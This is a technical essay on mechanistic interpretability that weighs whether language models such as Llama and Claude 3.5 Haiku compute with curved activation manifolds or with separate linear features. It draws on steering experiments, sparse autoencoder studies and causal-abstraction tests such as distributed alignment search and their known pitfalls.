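Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two paths in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered simple sums with weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The experiment had four steps:

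1. They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32 and averaged it over all prompts with the same correct answer.
2. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and drew a smooth curve exactly through the averages.
3. They drew a second curve through the model's average outputs, which are probability distributions over the possible answers.
4. They moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, once along the activation curve and once in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

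Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, words that were not days sometimes became more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from the output curve, and the straight path's score was 2.6 to 3 times as high on all four tasks.

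They also ran the test in reverse. They picked 20 outputs along the output curve and, starting from the straight line, searched for activations that would produce them. The search moved towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

In another task, the researchers assigned unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a five-by-five grid. The model read a random walk of 2,048 words over the grid and had to predict which word could come next. Its activations formed a curved sheet, and moving them along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row in the model's predictions while hardly changing the column. Moving them in a straight line again produced jumps. The grid existed only in the prompt, so the statistics of the training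 text cannot explain this sheet, although they can explain the circle of months.

### The pushes differed in more than their paths

In the comparison on sums, the curved push changed only the 64 principal components and left the rest of the prompt's activation alone, while the straight push replaced the whole activation. Some of the difference in scores could come from that.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model and confined both pushes to the same 64 components. The table gives both sets of scores, where lower means closer to the model's normal outputs. The two studies use different scales, so scores can be compared only within each study.

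| Task | Wurgaft: straight | Wurgaft: curved | Oozeer: straight | Oozeer: curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.1014 | 0.1011 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.1116 | 0.1152 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.0261 | 0.0232 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.1882 | 0.2076 |

When both interventions changed the same components, the curve's advantage almost disappeared, and the straight path did slightly better on months and ages. The shape of the path therefore can't explain all of the original difference. It may still matter, because neither intervention had much effect in this comparison. At the end of the path, the target answer had a probability of only 5% to 14%, and for weekdays it was the top prediction in just 29% of pairs.

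Oozeer and colleagues also tried a third kind of path, which replaced the whole activation and followed a geometry learned from the model's outputs. When the feature was age, the model's top prediction was an age at every step, but the path visited only 14% of the ages between the start and the target. A path can therefore give recognisable answers throughout without following the curve in order.

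### A car in a valley

The difference is easiest to see in Goodfire's car model, where moving activations along a straight line garbled the images or made the car jump, and moving them along a curve did neither. An encoder turns each image into 64 numbers, a recurrent network combines them with the driver's action, and a decoder draws the next image. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curve to the encoder's activations from 100 simulated drives.

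The curve almost closes on itself, because the encoder gives similar activations to the car at the left wall and the car near the goal. The straight-line distance between two activations is therefore almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how far apart the positions are in the model's ordering. A straight path can run into the activation for a third position, which explains the jumps. Yet a linear probe recovers the car's position with an R² of about 0.95, so someone who looked only at the probe would have had little reason to expect straight pushes to fail.

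The images are good evidence that the decoder handles activations on the curve better than activations off it. The numerical scores for this model are much less informative. Wurgaft and colleagues took the language model's output probabilities from the model itself, but for the car they calculated a distribution over positions from the encoder's activation, giving more probability to positions whose stored averages were nearer to it. Their reported correlation of 0.99 between "activation" and "behaviour" therefore compares the activations with a function of the same activations.

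### The mean and spread of a prediction

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered a quantity that is not given in the prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. The activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along one curve, and those for standard deviations from 20 to 200 along another.

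They then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 without changing the standard deviation of 100. Pushing in a straight line towards the average activation for 700 moved the mean but also made the prediction much more spread out. Moving along the curve kept the spread close to 100.

This looks like a clear case of a network that needs its curve, but the push was in the last layer. Only a rescaling step and a weighted sum come after it, so hardly anything is left that could compute with the position. We can even work out what the weighted sum should do. Leaving the rescaling aside, each number's score halfway along a straight path is the average of its scores at the two ends. For two exact bell curves with a standard deviation of 100, the score of a number *x* falls with its squared distance from the mean, and

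½(x − 300)² + ½(x − 700)² = (x − 500)² + 200²

The 200² term is the same for every *x*, so it cancels in the softmax. The result is a bell curve with a mean of 500 and the original standard deviation of 100. A straight path could therefore have worked perfectly. The extra spread must come from the rescaling or from the model's predictions not being exact bell curves, and neither involves a later layer operating on the curve.

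A wide prediction also doesn't mean that the activation is broken. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the mean of the model's prediction moved quickly, but its spread grew and took about 300 tokens to settle. So the model also left the curve of constant spread when it moved from one belief to the other on its own.

### Seven stored points would pass the test

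Suppose Llama stores the seven days along seven perpendicular directions, and each day's score is ten times the activation's coordinate along that day's direction. This is a version of the earlier network with seven detectors, so it doesn't matter which days are neighbours.

When an activation moves from Monday to Thursday along a straight line, Monday's coordinate falls from 1 to 0 while Thursday's rises from 0 to 1. Tuesday and Wednesday stay at 0, so the answer jumps from Monday to Thursday. A curve drawn through the seven points in calendar order passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, so the answer changes in that order. Wurgaft and colleagues reported these results as evidence for the geometry.

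A network that really did use a flat circle would behave differently. Suppose the score of a day is ten times the dot product of the activation with that day's point on the circle. Halfway along the straight path, Tuesday and Wednesday score 2.0 each, and Monday and Thursday score 0.5. On the curve, Tuesday and Wednesday would score 9.0. The straight path therefore passes through the same days in the same order, only with weaker scores, which could let unrelated words overtake them. Jumps between distant days fit separate points better than they fit a flat circle. (A curve that twists through more dimensions would fall somewhere in between.)

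The agreement between distances has the same weakness. Wurgaft and colleagues found that distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve were strongly correlated, from 0.89 for months to 0.999 for letters and ages. But if we connect any separate points in the same order on two curves, with similar gaps between neighbours, the distance along each curve depends mostly on the number of steps between points. The correlation would be nearly perfect for the seven perpendicular days too. The formula that gave the car's distribution over positions is itself a lookup of nearby stored points, so a lookup can produce ordered results along a curve.

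The reverse test is harder to dismiss, because the search started on the straight line and was not given the activation curve's location. However, some of its target outputs were very close to the ordinary outputs for Tuesday and Wednesday, and the ordinary activations for those days are an obvious way to produce such outputs.

Other experiments suggest that later layers do treat activations somewhat like a set of separate points. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, took pairs of activations from ordinary text and moved around a circle through both, keeping the vector's length constant. They passed every point on the circle through several layers and measured how far apart neighbouring points ended up. The layers squeezed points together near each natural activation and stretched them apart in between. This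 pattern did not appear between artificial activations with the same average and correlations between coordinates as the natural ones.

Under this account, a push has little effect until the activation crosses a barrier, and then the later layers pull it towards a different region, which would look like a jump. But the pairs of activations came from random places in random documents, not from neighbouring values of one quantity. Finlayson and colleagues expect very similar activations to be more complicated and say they may lie on a low-dimensional surface, so a curve could still exist inside one region.

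The choice of layer also matters. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds the month and the offset at layer 18, so steering at layer 28 changes an answer the model has already computed. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished forming the geometry, and they list steering intermediate quantities as future work. Their experiment shows how the last few layers turn an activation into a word, but not how the model reached the answer.

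### A push that a lookup would round away

To separate the two explanations, a researcher could move an operation's inputs to points between the stored values before the operation takes place. Suppose a network adds two days to Monday on a weekday circle. The researcher moves Monday's activation 20 degrees towards Tuesday, and the activation for "two" 20 degrees towards "three". Neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, so each input is still closest to its original value. A network that looks up the nearest stored points will output Wednesday, while one that adds angles will end up 40 degrees past Wednesday, which is closer to Thursday.

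For Llama, a researcher would have to push activations along the circles based on ten, where the model appears to add months. Shifting both "August" and "six" by 0.4 of a step should make the sum 14.8 instead of 14, so the model should lean towards 15. If it kept answering 14 until one of the inputs was past the halfway point, a lookup would be the better explanation. A lookup that blended neighbouring answers smoothly would be harder to rule out with this test, so the researcher would also have to check the weights.

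Gupta and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind with train times, but they measured the predicted hour, not how the model adds days.

### When a straight push is good enough

Moving an activation along a straight line is a special case of moving it along a curve. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on steering image generators, states this explicitly. If γ(*z*) is the point on the path for the value *z*, steering raises the value by α by adding γ(*z* + α) − γ(*z*) to the activation. When the path is the straight line γ(*z*) = *c* + *zw*, this difference is always α*w*, so the same vector works from any starting point. On a curve, the right vector depends on where the activation starts. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* also says that straight steering works when the concept lies on a straight line.

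Pushing an activation a short distance in a straight line is fairly safe even on a curve, because the activation stays close to the curve. On a weekday circle of radius 1, the straight path from Monday to Tuesday goes at most 0.10 inside the circle, while the path from Monday to Thursday goes as far as 0.78 inside.

The path also matters less if we care only about where it ends. Finlayson and colleagues switched Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by adding a fixed vector at layer 16, the difference between the average activations for the two languages. The next token was then Chinese 59% of the time and clearly not Chinese 17% of the time; the rest were tokens such as punctuation. Scaling the vector by the best single strength improved these figures to 68% and 11%. Adjusting the strength for each token, so that the activation landed in the middle of the Chinese region, gave 69% and 10.6%.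 This adjustment helped a little more on text from outside Wikipedia, where it raised the share of Chinese tokens from 75% to 78%. All of these methods moved activations in a straight line, and the gains came from better choices of how far to move them.

Finally, moving the activation in a straight line should work if the operation uses only one direction, as Qwen's comparison of two numbers seems to. Both the straight path and the curved path from 12 to 99 would move the activation steadily along that direction, so both should change the result of the comparison at a sensible point. Success with the curved path would therefore not be evidence that Qwen uses the curve to compare numbers.

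## One curve or a family of separate directions

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to compute with a curve when it compares a character count with a line width. But we could also describe the same activations using separate directions, by dividing the curve into short stretches, giving each stretch its own direction, and writing every activation as a sum of one or two of these directions. With enough directions, this works for a curve of any shape. A sceptic can therefore say that the network contains only linear features and that the curve is something we draw through them.

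This objection goes further than the objection that a circle is just two linear features, which kept both coordinates and the rule for combining them. Here, each direction represents its own range of values, and the order of the ranges no longer seems to matter.

### Ten features or one curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes Haiku's character count both as one curve and as a family of separate directions. The researchers began with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of these features track the count. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them. Adding the ten features' directions, each weighted by its feature's strength, closely reproduces the curve through all 150 counts,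 with slight kinks near each direction.

We can also describe the boundary heads in two ways. In terms of features, each head matches every pair of features with some strength, for example "the current line has 35 to 50 characters" with "the previous line had 40 to 60". If ten features covered the line widths too, we would need 100 numbers to describe each head. In terms of curves, the head slides one curve along the other, and we need only one number, the offset, to describe how far.

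Gurnee and colleagues regard the separate features and the single curve as two views of the same object. They say the features describe the computation correctly, but with many more pieces than necessary, and they call this extra length a "complexity tax".

We can also use the table to answer the sceptic. If we list the features in order of count and width, the large numbers should form a band just off the diagonal, as they do for the researchers' probes. A lookup table with arbitrary entries would have no such band, whatever order we put the features in. The curve's order is therefore a fact about the weights under either description. When we describe the curve as separate directions, its order appears in the table of interactions.

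The features still had a practical advantage, because the researchers learned from them what to look for. Before that, they had tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching, and made little progress. They didn't yet distinguish the character count from the line width, or expect the model to store the width only at line breaks. It is also easy to fit a curve to a character count, because we can calculate the count for any text, but for most concepts nobody knows which quantity to measure.

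### Why a sparse autoencoder breaks up a circle

If SAEs break a curve into pieces, the cause could be that the network represents it as separate directions, or it could be how SAEs work. The weekday circle shows how an SAE can produce the pieces by itself.

An SAE's strengths cannot be negative, so it needs four directions to cover the circle's two axes, a positive and a negative one for each axis. These four can reproduce every day exactly. Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), takes a strength of 0.62 along one direction and 0.78 along another, for a total of 1.40. With a separate direction for each day, Tuesday takes a single strength of 1. A common way of training SAEs penalises the total strength, so it favours seven directions over four.

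If the points fill the whole circle, extra directions still help, but by less and less. The table gives the largest total that any point needs when the directions are evenly spaced.

| Directions | Largest total strength |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of directions. They worried that a large SAE might use up its directions on a few common curves and miss rarer features. In one simulation with a single curve of this kind, an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

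However, the SAEs stopped dividing up the shape much sooner when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. GPT-2's weekdays vary in this way, so the problem may not arise much in practice, though Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. For Haiku's character count, dictionaries of different sizes had features with very similar ranges, which suggests that the larger dictionaries were not dividing the curve into ever smaller pieces. Some features did split, but according to a second property. Three features were active at roughly 20 to 45 characters: one on lines of any width, one mainly on wide lines, and one mainly near the end of a line.

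### What SAEs do to curves in Llama

The most systematic study of this problem is by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve:

- In compact capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the subspace that contains the curve, and the same group is active all the way along it.
- In shattering, each direction is active on its own stretch, with little overlap.
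- In dilution, the directions overlap a good deal, but there are more of them than the subspace requires.

The first tests of SAEs used artificial data made by adding together a few shapes at a time, drawn from 48 shapes of eight kinds, including circles, helices and Möbius strips. The SAEs came closest to compact capture when about four directions could be active at once. With fewer active directions they shattered the shapes, and with many more they diluted them. The shapes stayed the same, so how an SAE divides a curve can depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Finding separate pieces in an SAE is therefore poor evidence that the network treats them as separate.

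They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined quantities such as dates, ages, temperatures and colours. All the SAEs diluted the curves, meaning that an SAE's best reproduction of a curve needed many more directions than the curve's subspace has dimensions. When the quantity was the year, some features were active on every tenth year and seemed to represent the last digit, while others represented the decade. On the temperature curve, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other.

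Labels like these at least hint at temperature. Goodfire gives an example with less informative labels, a curve of words arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore". It runs from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". Goodfire lists 23 SAE features that reconstruct this curve, with automatically generated labels that include words beginning with "Hor", terms related to statistical correlation, human evolutionary history, and the boundaries between XML tags. None of the labels mentions how a word ends. A careful reader might notice that "or" appears in many of them, but would probably think of spelling before rhyme. The essay doesn't test whether the model uses this curve to choose rhymes.

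Bhalla and colleagues tried to identify which features belong to the same curve by looking for features whose activity is related. Features on the same curve may be active together, or one may be consistently inactive when the other is active, as features for "Monday" and "Thursday" would be. For days, colours and temperatures, this method grouped the right features much better than comparing their directions, the method Engels and colleagues had used to find weekday circles. It also found a curve that nobody had been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

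They concluded that researchers should treat geometric objects as the basic units of interpretability. One of their reasons is that different SAEs had rather different features but agreed closely on the shape of each curve. This is good evidence that the curves are in the activations, but little evidence about what the network does with them. Every SAE was trained to rebuild the same activations, so any SAE that succeeds has to preserve their shape. In another experiment, they moved activations from the average for one value to the average for the next and found that the outputs changed smoothly, but a network with a separate detector for each value could produce the same result.

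Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the study for general readers, is more cautious. It calls SAEs useful as long as we remember their limitations, and says that finding the shapes is not enough, because we also need to know which operations the network performs on them.

### The case that directions are the real units

Unlike Bhalla and colleagues, who are realists about curves, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are realists about directions (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). They assume that every activation is a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed list. They then prove that no other list can reproduce all the activations exactly with fewer features at a time, and that any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many.

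Their example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person wants to mention a tree by itself. That requires another new word to cancel the "sidewalk" part of the meaning, so it would have been simpler to have "tree" and "sidewalk" from the start.

The theory predicts that larger SAEs will keep the common features of smaller ones instead of splitting them. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs of one kind at different sizes, while Bhalla and colleagues compared different kinds, so this result conflicts less with the Llama results than it seems to.

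They also argue that curves are consistent with their theory. They gave one of the models all 366 dates of the year, picked out twelve features related to months, and kept only the features' strengths, not their directions. These strengths reproduced the curved arrangement of the dates. Eight colour features did the same for 374 colours. So a curve can come entirely from which features are active together, even if the features' directions are unrelated. For example, if the "January" feature were also weakly active in early February, the strengths of the "January" and "February" features would place those dates between the two months.

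As with Haiku's table, though, the order of the months has only moved into the pattern of the strengths, and anyone explaining the model's behaviour would still have to describe it. The researchers also chose the features and the range of colours by inspection, so the result shows that a reconstruction is possible, not that it is typical.

This work doesn't settle the question for two further reasons. First, the uniqueness theorem assumes that every combination of *K* features occurs in some input. That may be reasonable for months, because a text can mention both January and July. But no line has both 20 and 120 characters, so the theorem doesn't apply to the features that cover Haiku's count. Second, the experiments use embeddings, which are a model's final output. No later layer operates on them, so the experiments cannot show whether a network computes with directions or with curves.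 Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on residual streams next.

### Red cubes and blue eggs

A third position is that neither description has to be the real one. Suppose a network looks at pictures of red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes, and has to say which kind each picture shows. We test it on twenty pictures. We could describe what it does in three ways:

1. It has twenty features, one for each picture, and each leads to the right answer.
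2. It has four features, one for each kind of object.
3. It has two features, colour and shape, and combines them.

All three descriptions can be accurate for the twenty pictures. They lie on a spectrum from memorised examples, through a division into cases, to the variables the network's algorithm actually uses (its computational primitives). A wider SAE might well move us from the third description towards the first, because using one feature at a time is sparser than using two.

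Each description has its uses. To check a network's behaviour, it may be enough to divide the inputs into four cases and test each one, as software testers do when they group inputs that a program should treat alike. Some knowledge also has no shorter description than a list. For example, a network has to memorise celebrities' birthdays one by one, so separate features are probably the best account of them we will get.

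Haiku's count fits this spectrum. The 150 probes treat each count separately, the ten features divide the counts into overlapping ranges, and the curve describes them all with a single variable. On this view, the right description depends on what we want to explain and how briefly we can explain it. Gurnee and colleagues take roughly this position, since they accept the features as a true description but prefer the curve where it is simpler.

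The spectrum does have an end, and it matters whether anyone has reached it. A sceptic might say that researchers have definitively identified primitives only in toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, such as networks that add modulo 113. Even in those networks, it took several attempts to explain how the neurons combine sines and cosines.

Evidence from language models has weakened this claim but not overturned it. Goodfire's *Neural Geometry*, an index of the company's research on the subject, describes the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B as part of "a general-purpose addition module". The same neurons serve several kinds of sum, so the mechanism is much more than a division into cases. Haiku's boundary heads are a similar example, for comparing quantities instead of adding them. But nobody has checked either mechanism against a formula on every possible input,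 as researchers did for the toy networks, so "definitively" still seems too strong for either.

### What could favour one description

Describing a feature as a curve can lead to different predictions than describing it as a list of directions, because the two descriptions commit us to different claims. If their predictions were always the same, we could choose between them only on convenience.

One difference is that a curve also includes the values between the listed ones. Sarfati and colleagues trained separate linear probes for different means in Llama-3.2-1B's predictions, and could then construct the probe for a mean of 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400, without further training. If the directions were unrelated, we would have no reason to expect this to work. The result is weaker evidence against overlapping features like Haiku's, which also cover the values in between.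 The comparison can't be made for weekdays, because Llama doesn't seem to represent anything between Monday and Tuesday on its circle.

The descriptions also differ in length. The rough count below leaves out the numbers that locate Haiku's six-dimensional subspace, since every description needs them.

| Description of the character count | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| 150 separate averages | 900 |
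| Ten features, each with a direction and a range | 80 |
| Three pairs of sines and cosines | 4 |

The four numbers are one basic period and a size for each pair. Sines and cosines fit the curve somewhat less well than the best possible components, so the comparison is not quite at equal accuracy. They don't account for Haiku representing high counts less precisely than low ones, though a few more numbers might correct for that. The saving is still large, but it is much smaller for the weekdays, where the alternative to a circle is only seven points in a plane. A short description also has to match what the model uses. For Qwen's comparison of two numbers, a straight line has a shorter description than the curve and seems to be the better match.

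The most informative difference is in how the descriptions extend to new values. A colour feature should still be active when we show the egg-and-cube network a red pyramid, but if the network has only four object features, we have little idea what it will do. Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix passed a test of this kind when it correctly placed numbers left out of the fit. A list of separate directions for the fitted numbers would have given us no information about where to put the rest.

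## Which tests could show that a network computes with a curve

Researchers usually use interventions to check whether a description of a curve matches what the network does. But if they have enough freedom in how they read the activations, they can get a perfect score for an algorithm that the network doesn't run, even if the network is untrained.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. An algorithm here is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. For "two days from Monday", it might have a variable for the day, another for the offset, and an output that is their sum modulo 7. The researcher chooses an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activation into a new list of numbers, and decides which of those numbers carry each variable. The algorithm is an abstraction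 of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching numbers in the network.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base prompt and replace the numbers for one variable with those from a run on a source prompt. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps that produce the algorithm's answer.

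Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that found Qwen's direction for comparing numbers, learns the map by gradient descent. In its usual form the map is a rotation, and *k* of the rotated coordinates carry the variable. If the columns of a matrix R are the *k* directions, a swap produces the activation

h(new) = h(base) + RRᵀ(h(source) − h(base))

Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the network's weights frozen, and the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs of prompts. When Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find where Llama-3.1-8B adds, the IIA for the month fell by about 80 points across the layer 18 MLP, because the model had begun to combine the month with the offset.

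A high IIA is no evidence about how a network arranges the days, as was also true for the network with seven detectors. Another algorithm could store each day as its place in alphabetical order, so that Friday is 1 and Monday is 2, and look up the answer in a table. It would give the same output as the adding algorithm on every possible swap, so the two must have the same IIA. Their outputs could differ only on a value between two days, and an interchange intervention never uses such a value because it takes all its values from real prompts.

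### Any algorithm for any network

A rotation can isolate the plane of a circle, but it cannot turn a position on the circle into an angle. That takes a nonlinear map, as does decoding the onion representation in small recurrent networks. It would therefore seem natural to let DAS learn nonlinear maps as well. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, the test becomes empty. Almost any network then matches almost any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

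- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible answer, with that answer scoring strictly higher than the rest.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one number left over in each layer.
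- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random starting weights almost surely meet the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for a language model with a large vocabulary, but it seems to hold in practice.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. Real inputs produce only countably many activations. The map gives each one a new list of numbers, chosen so that no number ever repeats in the same position. Any single number in the list therefore identifies the whole input.
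2. Each variable gets one position in the list. Its value can always be worked out from the number there, since that number identifies the input.
3. A swap mixes numbers from different inputs, which usually gives a list that no real input has. The algorithm determines what the answer should be in each such case.
4. The map has to turn the mixed list back into an activation. Uncountably many activations produce the required answer, because a small enough change to one that does leaves the top answer the same. Only countably many are already in use, so the map can always pick a fresh one.

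After a swap, the network gives the right answer because the map carries out the algorithm and selects an activation that leads to that answer.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one, using reversible neural networks for the nonlinear maps. In one language task, a model must complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the person giving is the first or the second one named. The nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. With linear maps, the IIA came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

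A second experiment is more informative because Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm they had trained each network to use. Let *a*, *b* and *c* each record whether two items match. The expressions "(*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*)" and "*b* and (*a* or *c*)" always have the same value, but computing them takes different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one small network to store the intermediate steps of the first expression and another to store those of the second. At the layer trained to store these steps, linear maps gave a nearly perfect IIA for the correct algorithm and only about 75% and 65% for the wrong one. Nonlinear maps gave a nearly perfect IIA for both algorithms.

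Learned maps have limits. On another task, one algorithm copied the first input into a variable. For this algorithm, the nonlinear map trained on 1.28 million examples never scored above 55%, even on those examples. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it scored above 99% on them, which looks like memorisation.

The task with names gives the most useful result for designing a test. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the nonlinear map on names that were not in its training sentences, it failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still scored 100% on the trained one. The linear map did reasonably well on the trained model.

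### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers had a similar worry long before DAS. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that running a program is trivial if it only requires that we can match a physical system's states to the program's states in the right order. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states, and we could label them with the steps of any program. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the program's state must correspond to parts of the system, and that the system's parts must affect each other in the way the program specifies.

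Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat causal abstraction as a precise version of Chalmers's requirement. They read the theorem as a stronger triviality argument, because it holds even though the map must respect causes and effects. They accept that, with no limit on the map, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm in a minimal sense that guarantees a way to control the network, but it doesn't follow that each of these algorithms explains anything.

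They give an example that is close to the problem of curves. A circuit receives two pairs of symbols and has to determine whether the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Another circuit checks the first pair but never uses the result, and computes the answer from all four symbols in a single step. A reversible relabelling of its variables makes this circuit an implementation of the obvious algorithm. The relabelling turns the unused result, which was only a readout, into a working variable, but changing that variable then means rewiring part of the circuit as well as changing a value.

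Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation also predicts what happens with new inputs. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we think she is using the obvious algorithm. She should then be able to compare pairs of arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. If she can't, we were wrong about what she had learned. The new names in the Pythia experiment were the same kind of test, and the map that had worked on an untrained model failed it.

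This reply seems right for curves too, but it leaves open which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues give one reason to start with linear maps: later parts of a system can easily use what a linear map can extract. They also expect that researchers will have to deal with more complicated shapes, and that the right restriction on maps will depend on the system and the task.

### When a linear swap misleads

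A swap can mislead even when the map is restricted to linear functions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect anything. A linear swap can still make gender appear to control the verb.

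Suppose the first coordinate is the gender neuron, at −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the second is the direction that controls the verb, at −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" is then at (−2, −1) and "the woman" is at (2, −1). Replacing the position of "the man" along the diagonal with that of "the woman" adds (2, 2), which gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now plural, so the model outputs "are". The swap changed the verb because the two inputs differ in the gender neuron, even though that neuron has no effect on the output and the verb direction doesn't encode gender.

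In the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found, the direction that changes the output hardly varies in normal use. Here the model uses the corresponding direction all the time, so checking for dormant directions would not reveal the problem. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS found such combinations in real models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Testing a plane instead of a single direction would not rule out the problem either, since Makelov and colleagues showed that their illusion extends to subspaces with more dimensions.

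A swap can also create an activation unlike any the network normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a disc of radius *r*. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is 1.41*r* from the centre. The same thing happens with almost every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. On the weekday circle, combining Monday's first coordinate with Wednesday's second gives (1.00, 0.97), which is well outside the circle. In the paper's experiments, DAS, sparse autoencoders and adding an average difference all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

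Often this does no harm, for example when the next layer's weights ignore the direction of the change. Grant and colleagues also give a small example where it does harm. A layer has three ReLU units, and the network puts an input in class A if their sum is above zero. Adding the average difference between the classes moves both of the natural class B activations into class A, which looks like a success. For one of them, however, the entire score comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural input, so the experiment produces the answer "A" in a way the network normally doesn't.

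Keeping the activation between natural ones would not solve this. In the same example, the point halfway between the two natural class A activations scores exactly zero, so the network doesn't classify it as class A. Any test of a curve that relies on midpoints could therefore mislead.

Grant and colleagues suggest checking whether an intervention switches on units that are normally silent, and repeating it in different contexts, because a side effect may show up in only some of them. They also tried a training term that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the same values. In a language model, adding a small amount of this term to the usual DAS training reduced the mismatch without lowering the IIA. On artificial data, a measure of the mismatch was 0.032 with the usual training and 0.007 with a version of the new term alone, and the IIA was nearly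 perfect with both. Directions found with less mismatch also tended to work better on new classes. Reducing the mismatch lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but doesn't remove it.

A test of a curve must also go outside the natural range, because the rival explanations make the same predictions for the seven real days.

### Seven tests and what each rules out

Joshi and colleagues compare this situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look and weigh the same, and only their response to a magnet tells them apart. Likewise, experiments on a network narrow the explanations to those that fit all the results so far. A strong claim that a network computes with a curve needs tests that rule out at least seven alternatives.

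A high score may come from the map rather than the network. To check, researchers can repeat the whole search on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If the score stays high, it is not evidence about anything the network learned. Researchers can also search the trained network for an algorithm that is known to be wrong. If the wrong algorithm scores 75% on a task with two possible answers, then a score of 75% for the proposed algorithm is little evidence that the network uses it.

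The researcher may have chosen the map because it gave the desired result. The remedy is a simple map, fixed in advance. For the weekday circle, it could be

activation = **c** + **a** cos θ + **b** sin θ

where θ goes up by a seventh of a turn each day, and **c**, **a** and **b** are fixed vectors. Researchers can estimate the three vectors from ordinary activations, before they look at the effect of any intervention. This guards against directions like the diagonal in the example about gender, which a search finds only because they change the output. The price is that the fitted plane may turn out to have no effect, but that would be informative too.

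If the curve is just a line drawn through known points, it won't predict where a new value goes. The formula above has three unknown vectors, so it can be fitted to any three days and tested on the other four. The number helix in GPT-J passed a similar test. Passing shows that the curve isn't an arbitrary description of the activations, but the network could still be using a lookup.

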